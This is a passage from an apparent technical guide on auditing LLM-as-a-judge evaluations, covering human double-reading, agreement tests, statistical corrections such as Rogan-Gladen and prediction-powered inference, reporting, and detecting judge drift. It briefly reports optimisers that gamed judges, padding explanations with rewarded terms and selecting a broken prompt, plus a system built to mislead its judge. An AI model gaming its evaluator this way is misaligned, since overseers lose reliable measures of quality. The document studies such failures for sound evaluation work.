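If the wrong answers are persuasive and readers catch only 35% of them, as on Wen and colleagues' reading task, a true share of 5% appears as 4.6%. The estimate is close only because the right answers that readers mark as wrong nearly offset the wrong answers they miss, and most of the answers on the list of errors would be right.

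Most of this bias can be removed by having two people label each answer separately and a third settle their disagreements, but not by reading more answers. If all three make independent errors at the rates above, together they will catch 97.2% of wrong answers and mislabel fewer than 0.3% of right ones, and the apparent share will fall to 5.1%. Only about 6% of answers need the third reader, so a sample of 300 takes roughly 620 readings.

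Readers' errors are not fully independent, however, because an answer that misleads one person is more likely to mislead the next. The third reader, or adjudicator, should be a specialist with more time, who weighs the evidence behind each label and doesn't know the judge's verdict. It also makes sense to give the adjudicator a random sample of answers on which the first two readers agreed. If some of the agreed labels are wrong, the readers share a blind spot.

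To measure readers' errors directly, the auditor slips in control items, which are answers already known to be right or wrong, and counts how many each reader mislabels. A small set of controls can reveal a bad reader more reliably than it can measure a good reader's error rate. If readers mark 3 of 100 correct controls as wrong, their true rate of such errors could be anywhere from 1% to 8.5%.

To save money, an auditor might recheck only the labels that disagree with the judge, which in a sample of passed answers are the ones readers marked wrong. A perfect recheck would fix every case where readers marked a right answer wrong, but it would miss every wrong answer they accepted. In the first example, the apparent share of wrong answers would drop from 7.35% to 4.5%, slightly below the true share. With the persuaded readers, it would drop to 1.75%, about a third of the true share. In *WhoSaidIt*,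 an expert reviewed mainly the cases where people and the model disagreed. This cleans up a dataset efficiently, but an audit should choose answers to reread at random or because people disagreed with each other about them.

Double reading can also show whether a judge tends to be too lenient or too strict. For *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), two people labelled 741 items from a judge's assessment of meeting summaries. They agreed with each other but not with the judge on 93 items, and the judge had been too lenient on 84 of those. Counting only items where both people agree filters out many reader mistakes, but it also leaves out the items that people found hardest.

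### How many readers should overlap

Two statistical tests give some guidance on how many people should label the same answers. Both assess whether a judge could replace one member of a group of human readers.

The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues devised, needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items. With only two, there is no consensus to compare anyone with. The test works as follows:

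1. Set one reader aside.
2. For each item, check whether the judge or that reader agrees better with the remaining readers, counting a tie for both.
3. Let J be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well, and H the share on which the reader does. The judge beats this reader if J is significantly greater than H − ε.
4. Repeat for every reader. The judge passes the test if it beats at least half of them, after a correction for running several tests.

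The allowance ε reflects the cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

Ties make the test easy to pass when one label dominates. In one set of summaries, people gave 89% of items the top score for consistency, and a judge that always gave the top score would have passed. Calderon and colleagues therefore suggest giving more weight to the rarer labels. In an audit of passed answers, the judge's verdict is always "pass", so the test would barely measure the judge's ability to catch errors. The test makes sense only if the shared items include plenty of wrong answers.

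Requiring the same people to label everything is often impractical. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Each item still needs at least three labels, but they can come from different people. A program repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human labels each and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance that works for several readers. It then replaces one label per item with the judge's and calculates alpha again. For three readers, the largest acceptable loss is

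margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

If human agreement is 0.60, swapping in the judge must not lower it below 0.56. The judge passes if the loss stays within that margin in about 95% of the draws. Around 100 items were often enough. In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets, 71 of 201 pairings passed with the default prompt. One dataset, of labelled photographs, had known correct answers. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

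Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1. An audit needs much higher agreement, because even careful readers can distort the estimate of a small false-pass share. Neither test can detect an error that the judge and the readers both make.

A reasonable plan for a sample of 300 passed answers is to have two people read every answer and a third settle disputes. Three people should read a random 100 of these from the start, so that the auditor can report how well the readers agree. Pairs should rotate, because two people who always work together may develop the same habits.

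Some researchers would rather spend the money on more items, each read once. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites work showing that this can be better for certain comparisons when the budget is large. That is plausible when comparing two systems, because the readers' mistakes affect both. The approach is less suitable for measuring a small false-pass share, because those mistakes can outnumber the real errors.

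### When experts reasonably differ

Some disagreements end when one reader sees the evidence and concedes a mistake. Others remain because the criteria can be read in more than one way. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that a rater may find several ratings of the same item reasonable, but the usual way of checking judges reduces all the ratings to a single correct one.

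The adjudicator should therefore determine whether a disagreement is about fact or interpretation before settling it. Voting is a bad way to decide questions of fact. If one of three readers opened the cited court ruling and found that the court had decided the opposite, the other two are wrong. When the disagreement is about interpretation, readers can mark both labels as defensible, and the auditor counts the answer by the protocol's rule for debatable cases.

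Sometimes the labels are finer than necessary. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two experts and a judge classified what happened to a model's claim after a user disagreed with it. With four categories, the experts' kappa was only 0.54, and even where they agreed, the judge matched them just 45% of the time. When the categories were reduced to whether the model kept or dropped its claim, the judge matched the experts 85% of the time. An auditor who only needs to know whether an answer would harm a customer should ask that question directly.

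Other tasks are hard even when there are few categories. The four experts in *The Collaboration Tax* agreed least, with a kappa of 0.40, when they had to spot made-up values in long transcripts. The judge agreed much more with their majority vote, at 0.71. The researchers take this as a sign that a majority vote evens out individual differences. That is plausible, but the higher agreement doesn't show that the majority found every made-up value.

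Whole groups of readers can also reach opposite conclusions. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) examined three published human evaluations that two other teams had each repeated under closely matched conditions. In all three cases, one repetition supported the original result and the other contradicted it. Huidrom and Belz used language models to decide which repetition to believe, and the models' judgements strongly supported the one that matched the original. An audit of an automated judge can't settle a dispute this way, because the models may share the errors the audit is looking for. The auditor should instead compare how the two groups understood the instructions and, if that doesn't explain the difference, have a third group of people read a random part of the sample.

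## Correcting the judge's reported score

With trustworthy labels, the auditor can also correct the accuracy the judge reports for the whole log. The judge passed 16,000 of the log's 20,000 answers, so it reported an accuracy of 80%. To check this figure, people must read some of the 4,000 failed answers as well as some of the passes. Suppose they read a random 100 of the failed answers and find that 30 are right.

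| Stratum | Answers in the log | Answers read | Right in the sample | Estimated right in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated passes | 12,000 | 200 | 190 | 11,400 |
| Other passes | 4,000 | 200 | 160 | 3,200 |
| Fails | 4,000 | 100 | 30 | 1,200 |
| Total | 20,000 | 500 | 380 | 15,800 |

The corrected accuracy is 15,800 out of 20,000, or 79.0%. The standard error formula for passed answers works here too, with a third term for the fails and weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The standard error is 1.42 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 76.2% to 81.8%. Without the weights, the sample accuracy would be 380 out of 500, or 76%.

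### Errors that cancel out

The judge's 80% is close to the true score, but many of its verdicts are wrong. It passed about 1,400 wrong answers, which went to customers, and failed about 1,200 right ones. These errors mostly cancel out in the score, so the 2,600 wrong verdicts raise it by only 200 answers, or one percentage point.

In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checked whether items that language models recommended were in a catalogue. The judge wrongly accepted 8 items and wrongly rejected 16, but these errors changed the measured rate by only 4 percentage points. The human labellers could see the judge's verdicts, so they may have overlooked other errors.

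How well the errors cancel depends on how accurate the answering system is. The judge in the example passes 92.4% of right answers (14,600 of 15,800) and 33.3% of wrong ones (1,400 of 4,200). At these rates, its score is exactly right only for a system that is about 81% accurate. It would report 63% for a system that is right half the time, and 86.5% for one that is right 90% of the time. If the company improved its chatbot from 79% to 90%, the judge's score would rise by only 6.5 points instead of 11.

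### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a method for using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges.

Let a be the true accuracy, P the judge's pass rate, s its sensitivity (the fraction of right answers it passes) and m its miss rate. The passes consist of right answers that the judge accepted and wrong answers that it missed, so

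P = sa + m(1 − a)

Solving for a gives

a = (P − m) / (s − m)

In the example, the formula gives (0.800 − 0.333) / (0.924 − 0.333), or 79.0%. This matches the earlier figure, but the match is not extra evidence because both rates come from the same weighted counts. The formula is more useful, but less reliable, when an auditor knows the rates from another set of answers and has only the judge's verdicts on the new ones.

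The correction is unreliable when a judge passes wrong answers almost as often as right ones, because the formula divides by the difference between the two rates. Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones (its miss rate), and the true accuracy is 80%. Its pass rate will be 88%. If the auditor measures the miss rate as 75%, the corrected accuracy is 87%, but it falls to 60% if the auditor measures 85%. Errors of this size are likely, since even 100 labelled wrong answers leave a margin of error of about 8 points on the miss rate.

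The formula can also give impossible results. In the catalogue study, one set of films had only three labelled items from outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates for that set were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge looked for defects in the work of AI agents that handle transactions. The judge flagged nothing in one batch, although people confirmed 23 defects in it. The correction put the defect rate at zero or below, because it can only rescale what the judge reports.

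The correction can also go wrong if the answers have changed since the miss rate was measured. Suppose the auditor of the 20,000 answers had taken a miss rate of 15% from an older log whose errors were easier to spot. The corrected accuracy would be (0.80 − 0.15) / (0.924 − 0.15), or 84%, which is further from the truth than the judge's own score.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case when comparing two small models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both scores with error rates measured on only one model's answers, Gemma's deficit grew to 33 points, with a margin of error that ruled out a tie. The difference between the judge's sensitivity and miss rate was 38 points on Qwen's answers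 but only 9 on Gemma's.

Fiedler recommends measuring this difference separately for each model before sharing rates between them, but this does not always prevent errors. On mathematics questions, where the judge's rates did not differ clearly between the models, sharing them turned a true gap of 0.3 points into one of 8.9 points in the opposite direction.

The margin of error for the corrected score should include the uncertainty in both of the judge's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random set of papers and new values for both rates. The result still depends on the judge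 having the same error rates across all the pairs.

Choi and colleagues point out that the same formula can correct for mistakes by human readers. In the earlier example, readers caught 90% of wrong answers and marked 3% of right ones as wrong, so a false-pass share of 5% appeared as 7.35%. The correction gives (0.0735 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 5%. But if the 3% comes from 3 mistakes on 100 control items, the true rate could be between 1% and 8.5%. A rate of 1% would give a corrected share of 7.1%, and a rate of 8.5% would give a negative share. Double reading is usually safer than this correction.

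### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a method that needs neither the sensitivity nor the miss rate. It starts with the judge's average over all the answers and adds the average correction that people make on a random sample:

corrected score = judge's average on all answers + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the sample

Right answers and passes count as 1, and wrong answers and fails count as 0. Each false pass therefore adds −1 to the total correction, each wrongly failed answer +1, and each correct verdict 0. A simple random sample of 500 answers from the log would contain about 35 false passes and 30 wrongly failed answers. The average correction would be (30 − 35) / 500, or −1 percentage point, which would lower the score from 80% to 79%.

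The method works even if the judge is inaccurate or biased, but it assumes that the labels are right, the same judge graded every answer, and the sample was drawn at random from the log. If the auditor sampled some strata more heavily, the corrections need weights. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions also assume that earlier labels did not influence which items people labelled next.

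With a poor judge, this estimate can be less precise than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ avoids the problem by adjusting how much the judge contributes:

corrected score = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. With a pass-or-fail judge and a large log, the best value is roughly the share of passed answers that are correct minus the share of failed answers that are correct. In the example, this is 0.9125 − 0.30, or about 0.61.

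The next table compares the methods on a simple random sample of 500 answers from the log. The margins of error are in percentage points.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 | 3.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | 2.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with both rates measured on the sample | 4.7 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than even the untuned method, unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that no standard method beats the tuned version when the judge only passes or fails answers. Tuning λ then has essentially the same effect as weighting the passes and fails by their numbers in the log, so an auditor who has already weighted the strata, as described at the start of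 this section, gains little from further correction.

The tuned method can give much narrower intervals than the Rogan-Gladen correction. Chen, Lu and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models on Chatbot Arena, using fewer than 50 human votes per comparison along with verdicts from GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2. The 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan-Gladen correction and 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned method.

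Tuning doesn't correct every judge's scores. In Fiedler's biology test, the tuned method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, even though it used labels for both models.

### Calibrating a judge compared with reading answers

An auditor can use human labels to estimate accuracy directly, or to measure a judge's error rates and then correct the judge's score. Choi and colleagues compared the two methods on multiple-choice questions, using the answer keys in place of human labels. They used 8,000 text questions from MMLU-Pro and 1,000 questions from MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

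They first tested direct auditing on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, dividing the answers into strata by the model's stated confidence. They drew 5,000 samples for each method and sample size and compared the estimates with GPT-5.5's true accuracy of 80.54%. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation and 2.46 under proportional allocation. Variance-based allocation reduced the error only slightly further, to 2.41, even with perfect knowledge of how much the labels varied in each stratum.

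A simple random sample of 200, which ignores confidence, would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points. Proportional allocation was therefore modestly better, and equal allocation was much worse.

For the second option, eight models judged one another's answers, which made 56 pairs of judge and answering model on each benchmark. Choi and colleagues calculated how many labels each option would need for the same precision:

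labels for direct auditing / labels for calibration = a(1 − a)(s − m)² / [a√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − a)√(m(1 − m))]²

Calibrating the judge needs fewer labels only if this ratio is above 1. The ratio was above 1 for 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and none on MMMU-Pro.

The main reason is that most judges passed nearly all the right answers but also many of the wrong ones, so the gap between s and m was small. Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on GPT-5.5 were 84% correct, but the ratio was only 0.25, so calibration would have needed four times as many labels as direct auditing. The best ratio, 1.45, came from GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. For the judge in the 20,000-answer example, the ratio is 0.61.

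Several conditions of the comparison favoured the judges:

- The ratio assumes an unlimited number of free verdicts.
- It assumes that the auditor can obtain the best mix of right and wrong answers for measuring the two rates. In practice, people don't know which answers are wrong until they have read them. In the example log, they would have to read about five random answers to find one wrong one.
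- The alternative was simple random sampling, not the more precise proportional allocation.

The 6 successes are also calculated ratios, not trial results. Choi and colleagues measured each judge's error rates using the full answer key, which a real auditor would not have.

Even with the cost of running the judge included, calibration was cheaper for each of the six pairs once the price of a human label passed a break-even point. That point ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55 per label and was below $5 for five of the six pairs. An expert who spends ten minutes on an answer will often cost more than $5, so the number of labels needed for calibration is a greater obstacle than the cost of running the judge.

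Choi and colleagues tested only the Rogan-Gladen approach, so the remaining judges could still be useful with tuned prediction-powered inference. With GPT-5.5's pass rates on MMMU-Pro (84% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones), Rogan-Gladen calibration would need about four times as many labels as direct auditing. With the tuned method, each label would instead be as informative as about 1.24 labels in a direct audit.

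### Limits on what a judge can save

That figure comes from a formula for the most that a judge's verdicts can add to a random sample of labels. If ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the human labels, then

effective number of labels ≤ number of labels / (1 − ρ²)

In the 20,000-answer example, the correlation is 0.60, so 500 labels give about as much precision as 780 would without the judge. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives an equivalent rule of thumb that the number of labels needed falls by roughly ρ², here 36%. Running the judge on millions more answers would not help, because people would still need to measure its errors.

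In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, it can at most double the effective number of labels. This situation is common because developers often use existing models to judge a new one that may be better.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and 90 of the judge's 100 verdicts are correct. In the best case, the judge fails all 10 wrong answers and also 10 right ones. Each human label, combined with the judge's verdicts, is then as informative as 1.8 human labels alone. But a judge that passes all 100 answers also gives 90 correct verdicts, and it adds no information. An agreement rate therefore doesn't show how many human labels a judge will save, and false passes reduce that number especially sharply.

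A better judge raises the limit. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the answering model, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. In the example log, the judge makes 2,600 mistakes and the chatbot makes 4,200, so the limit is about 3.2, but the actual gain is 1.57.

Dorner and colleagues tested models from 2024 on two benchmarks. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the gain stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The gain was slightly larger when the judge gave a probability instead of a verdict. The theoretical limit applies equally to newer models because it depends on how the judge compares with the answering model.

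The limit assumes that people label a simple random sample. It does not apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, because the judge can then be much more accurate than the answering model. Later researchers have saved more labels by changing these conditions or asking a different question.

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, used earlier models' results to choose which benchmark questions to ask a new model. They matched the precision of uniform sampling with as little as a fifth of the questions. An auditor can't do this with a log of new questions, for which no earlier results exist. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that uniform sampling sometimes did better than more adaptive rules for choosing questions.

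In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), Gao, Hu and colleagues send an item to people more often when its label is hard to predict, then correct for this using the known selection probabilities. On data from Chatbot Arena, they needed about 870 labels to reach a set precision, while the best rival method needed about 1,100. The margin of error remains valid whenever the auditor stops, so the method suits continuous auditing. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) found that the benefit of choosing items this way depends partly on how unevenly the judge's errors are spread, because there is little reason to check some answers more than others if the judge is equally unreliable on all of them.

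It can take far fewer labels to rank systems than to measure their accuracy. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) ordered 99% of pairs of systems correctly with reference labels for 5% of their data, at a fourteenth of the usual cost. They used a small labelled sample to test whether the judge's calibration held for each system. One system, designed to mislead the judge, failed this test, so they did not report a score for it.

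When two versions of a system attempt the same tasks, the judge's mistakes can partly cancel in the comparison. Li shows that they cancel only to the extent that the judge makes similar mistakes on both versions.

### Choosing an estimator

For most audits, the best choice is the weighted average from the start of this section. It needs only a random sample from each stratum, and its calculation is easy for someone else to check. Other situations call for different methods:

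| Situation | What to use |
|---|---|
| Random labels from every stratum of the log | The weighted average |
| A judge that gives a probability or a fine-grained score | Tuned prediction-powered inference |
| Fewer than about 20 labels in total | Human labels alone, with an interval designed for small samples |
| A judge that passes wrong answers almost as often as right ones | Human labels alone, or the weighted average if there are plenty of labels |
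| No labels from this log, but recent error rates for the same judge on similar answers | The Rogan-Gladen correction, as a rough estimate |
| A comparison of two systems | Separate labels for each system, on the same questions where possible |

If the budget allows, labeling even 50 answers from the new log is a useful check on borrowed error rates. The auditor can compare the Rogan-Gladen estimate with the share of these answers that people mark correct. A large difference suggests that the borrowed rates no longer apply.

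Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends planning the numbers of human and automated ratings together, with more human ratings for the kinds of answer on which the judge predicts people's opinions poorly. An auditor can do this by making those answers a separate stratum.

The protocol should also name the estimator, because the choice can change the result considerably. For the example log, the unweighted sample gives 76%, the weighted average gives 79%, and a borrowed miss rate gives 84%.

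## Reporting the result, repairing the judge and auditing again

An audit report should let someone who took no part in the audit recalculate the result. To arrive at 8.75% for the log with 16,000 passed answers, the reader needs each stratum's size and error count as well as the total of 50 wrong answers in a sample of 400.

The table shows what a report on that audit might contain. The entries on severe errors, readers and withheld material are invented. The last column gives the closest question in LLJ Cards, the 45-question checklist by Chehbouni and colleagues.

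| Item | Entry in the report | Nearest question in LLJ Cards |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The auditors chose the sample and the criteria, and the company paid | Who uses the judge, what their background is and who funds the work |
| Judge | Model version, settings, prompt, pass mark and the code that reads its replies | Much the same |
| Sampling | 200 of 12,000 top-rated passes (1 in 60) and 200 of 4,000 others (1 in 20) | How the team created its test set |
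| Counts | 10 wrong top-rated answers and 40 wrong others | Whether the team gives separate results for different groups |
| False-pass share | 8.75%, with a 95% interval from 6.1% to 11.4% | Statistical analysis "if appropriate" |
| Severe errors | Three, all top-rated, with a description of each | What harm a wrong evaluation could do |
| Readers | Two per answer, who agreed on 376 of 400 and mislabelled 2 of 60 control items | None |
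| Withheld | The text of two answers, at the company's request | Limitations, including anything left out of the analysis |
| Next audit | After any change to the judge or the chatbot | How often the team will re-evaluate the judge |

LLJ Cards has gaps on sampling and readers because it is meant for teams describing their own judges. A team could answer all 45 questions without any outsider reading the answers its judge graded. But an auditor should borrow two of the questions and ask whether the team changed its criteria during tuning and how it decided to stop. The replies help readers estimate how much tuning has inflated the team's own agreement figures.

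The report should also state how many of the judge's replies the software could not read, and what it did with them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that rewrote a judge prompt to bring its scores closer to human ones. One rewrite replaced all the grading criteria with a placeholder. The scoring code could not read the judge's replies to this prompt, so it silently gave every item 3 out of 5. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the program selected the broken prompt.

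Missing records can make a result impossible to interpret. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, pairs of judges debated which of two answers was better, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points between the first and last rounds. But the software had counted unreadable first-round replies as votes for the first answer, and nobody had stored the replies, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the debate.

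Some secrecy is reasonable if the report is open about it. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe judges at Netflix that check short explanations of why the service recommends a title. The paper says it withholds the definitions of the criteria and the names of the models. Readers can follow the method but can't tell whether the criteria are sensible. An audit report should state what it leaves out, who made that decision and whether the auditors agreed with it.

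### Choices after a bad result

The quickest response is to correct the published score, for example from 80% to 79%. This is enough if people use only the overall score, but it doesn't fix the 1,400 wrong answers that customers received. A company should withdraw the score if the interval is too wide to support its claim, or if the score compares several systems and the auditors have labels for only one.

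Sending a class of answers to people makes sense when the errors are concentrated in that class. The 4,000 less confident passes contain 800 of the 1,400 false passes. At ten minutes per answer, reading them all would take about 670 hours and uncover one false pass for every five answers read. Reading the 12,000 top-rated answers would take 2,000 hours and uncover one for every 20. But reading only the first group would miss the 600 confident false passes.

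Where a missing answer does little harm, the system can withhold doubtful answers instead. Netflix's system rewrites a rejected explanation up to three times and drops it if it still fails. Kong and colleagues reason that a bad explanation damages trust, while a missing one is only a lost opportunity.

When the judge lacked evidence, the natural fix is to give it tools and source documents. Reference answers need more care, since *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that adding one to the prompt helps only modestly unless the prompt explains how to use it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines judges that depart from the reference because of what they learned in training.

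A judge can also write its own reference by answering the question first. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), this made the judge much better at detecting wrong answers when its own answer was right, but it tended to penalise correct answers when its own was wrong. The method therefore suits only subjects in which the judge is reliable.

The last option is to change the judge's prompt or model. Teams often add a rule for each known error, but this didn't help in Wahi's six attempts to improve a judge that scored 54 collections of code. One program never released the memory it used, yet the judge had given it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert had given it 1. After Wahi added a rule to limit the scores of such programs, the judge matched the reference score on 25 of the 54 collections, the same number as at the start. After a rule for a second known fault, it matched 23.

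Agreement rose to 28 when Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score. That is only three more than at the start, so chance could explain the overall gain. Also, a model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the collections.

### Why a repaired judge needs a fresh sample

The team needs to see the errors to repair the judge, so the auditor should hand them over once the result is final. After the team has used these errors to tune the judge, testing it on them again will show little more than whether those particular errors were fixed.

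Suppose the team receives all 50 wrong answers from the audit. The repaired judge rejects all of them and still passes the 350 right answers, so its false-pass share on the old sample is zero. But on new answers the share is 7%, down from 8.75%. The repair has removed only about a fifth of the false passes, because most errors in the new answers don't resemble the 50 that the team saw.

Wahi found a similar gap. One prompt matched senior engineers' scores on 80% of the 15 collections used for tuning, but matched the reference scores on only 51.9% of all 54 collections. That implies a match rate of about 41% on the other 39, although part of the drop may come from the use of model-made reference scores.

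It takes many labels to detect a fall from 8.75% to 7%. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, use the standard rule that a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 standard errors. For a difference of 1.75 percentage points, the standard error must therefore be 0.625 points. If people read n randomly chosen passes from each version of the judge, then

n = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (standard error)²

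n = (0.0798 + 0.0651) / 0.00625² ≈ 3,700

The auditor would need about 7,400 labels in total. With 400 from each version, the audit has only about a 15% chance of detecting the improvement, and an 18% chance of making the repaired judge look worse than the old one.

The auditor rarely has to measure the improvement this way. If the protocol allows at most 4 wrong answers in 200, as in the tax example, a judge with a false-pass share of 7% has less than a 1% chance of being accepted. A fresh sample of 200 is therefore enough to show that this judge isn't ready.

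The auditor can check whether the repair helped at all by running both versions on the same new answers and having people read only those on which the verdicts differ. Suppose the old version passes 16,000 new answers, of which 1,400 are wrong. The repaired version fails 400 of the 16,000 and passes nothing that the old version failed. If 308 of the 400 are wrong, 1,092 wrong answers remain among the 15,600 that still pass, which is 7%.

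People who read a random 100 of the 400 newly rejected answers will find about 77 wrong ones. The false-pass share falls whenever the newly rejected answers are wrong more often than the old version's passes were, so judging by these 100 labels, it almost certainly fell. The other 23 or so are right answers that now fail. The new false-pass share is still unknown, because nobody has read the answers that both versions pass.

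A check that takes even less work is to give the team a random 25 of the 50 errors and keep the rest secret. If the repaired judge rejects all 25 that the team saw but only five or six of the others, the team has fitted the judge to the examples it was given.

A judge that has been repaired automatically also needs a fresh audit. *AutoRefine* (2026) adjusts judges of code according to what later happens to the code. Its developers acknowledge that this is a noisy guide to quality, and they leave an independent, representative audit to future work.

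### Changes that call for a new audit

An audit result applies to one judge grading one system's answers to one mix of tasks. A change to any of the following can make it out of date:

- the judge's model
- the judge prompt, the pass mark or the code that reads the judge's replies
- the answering model or its instructions
- the mix of tasks

A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, published in July 2026, made 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions in two model families. Only the step from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B clearly improved accuracy, and only on two datasets, rising from 46% to 62% on one of them. None of the nine steps between MiniMax releases made a statistically significant difference, and the largest change was 2.2 percentage points.

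Zhang and Yang found that updates can also change how a judge uses its scoring scale. They had successive versions of several models score research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. Mistral Small 3.2 wrote specific reasons for each proposal but gave 93% of them the same score. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the spread in its scores. The model had no such problem when it judged code reviews.

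The old judge's errors are also a poor guide to the new judge's errors. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested five judging methods with two underlying models. Only 22 cases were misjudged by at least four of the five methods with both models.

Changes to the answering system also matter, partly because developers may tune it to get more answers past its judge. In one of Wahi's tests, an automatic optimiser instructed a contract-review system to fill its explanations with terms the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23% to 80%, but the system did not get better at finding faults in contracts.

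Before switching to a new judge, a team can run a quick check that Zhang and Yang designed. It takes about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of proposals of known quality:

1. If more than half of the scores are identical, or if sound and flawed proposals get similar scores, don't use the new judge.
2. If the ranking changes by more than it does when one judge scores the same proposals twice, keep the old judge or rescore everything.
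3. If only the general level of the scores has shifted, and this changes more than 10% of decisions, recalibrate the scores.

Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing much of their data. The check can also understate a change. For GPT-5.5, 12.5% of decisions changed on the fixed set, compared with 33% on the wider pool. The check can rule out a broken judge with little effort, but only a new audit can measure the false-pass share.

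In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li (2026) detects unannounced updates to a judge model by having it regrade a fixed set of human-labelled answers at regular intervals. These answers never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. In one test, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 fixed answers and one regrading for every five new answers, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 new answers. With 50 fixed answers and a quarter as many regradings, it detected the switch in only 4 runs.

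### Continuous auditing

In a continuous audit, every answer the judge passes has at least a minimum chance of going to a human reader, and the auditor updates the estimate as labels arrive. The usual 95% interval is unsuitable because it assumes the auditor calculates it once, at a time fixed in advance. An auditor who recalculates it every day is more likely to be misled at some point. When Li repeated an ordinary statistical test after every regraded answer, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

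The method that Gao and colleagues published in November 2026 gives an interval that stays valid whenever the auditor looks:

1. Each new answer gets a chance of human review that rises with the uncertainty a program predicts from the outputs of several cheap judges, but never falls below a fixed minimum. The program weights the labels to match.
2. For every possible value of the average, the program keeps the account of an imaginary gambler who bets against that value. If the value is the true one, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting stake.
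3. The interval consists of all the values against which the gambler has not reached that point.

On Chatbot Arena, Gao and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the same answer as people about 62% of the time. They needed about 870 labels to get an interval 10 percentage points wide. An ordinary interval of that width would take only about 360 randomly chosen labels, provided that the auditor calculated it once. Being able to check the result at any time therefore more than doubles the labelling here, and an auditor who reports once a year doesn't need to do that.

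To estimate the false-pass share, an auditor would apply the method to passed answers only. The minimum chance of review then matters a great deal for top-rated answers, which the program will tend to classify as safe. With a minimum of 1 in 100, people would read about 120 of the 12,000 top-rated answers and find about 6 of the 600 wrong ones. Each wrong answer they found would count 100 times, so finding one more or one fewer would noticeably change the estimate. Reviewing answers on which judges disagree is no substitute, because in Gao and colleagues' simulations it did markedly worse than giving every answer the same chance of review.

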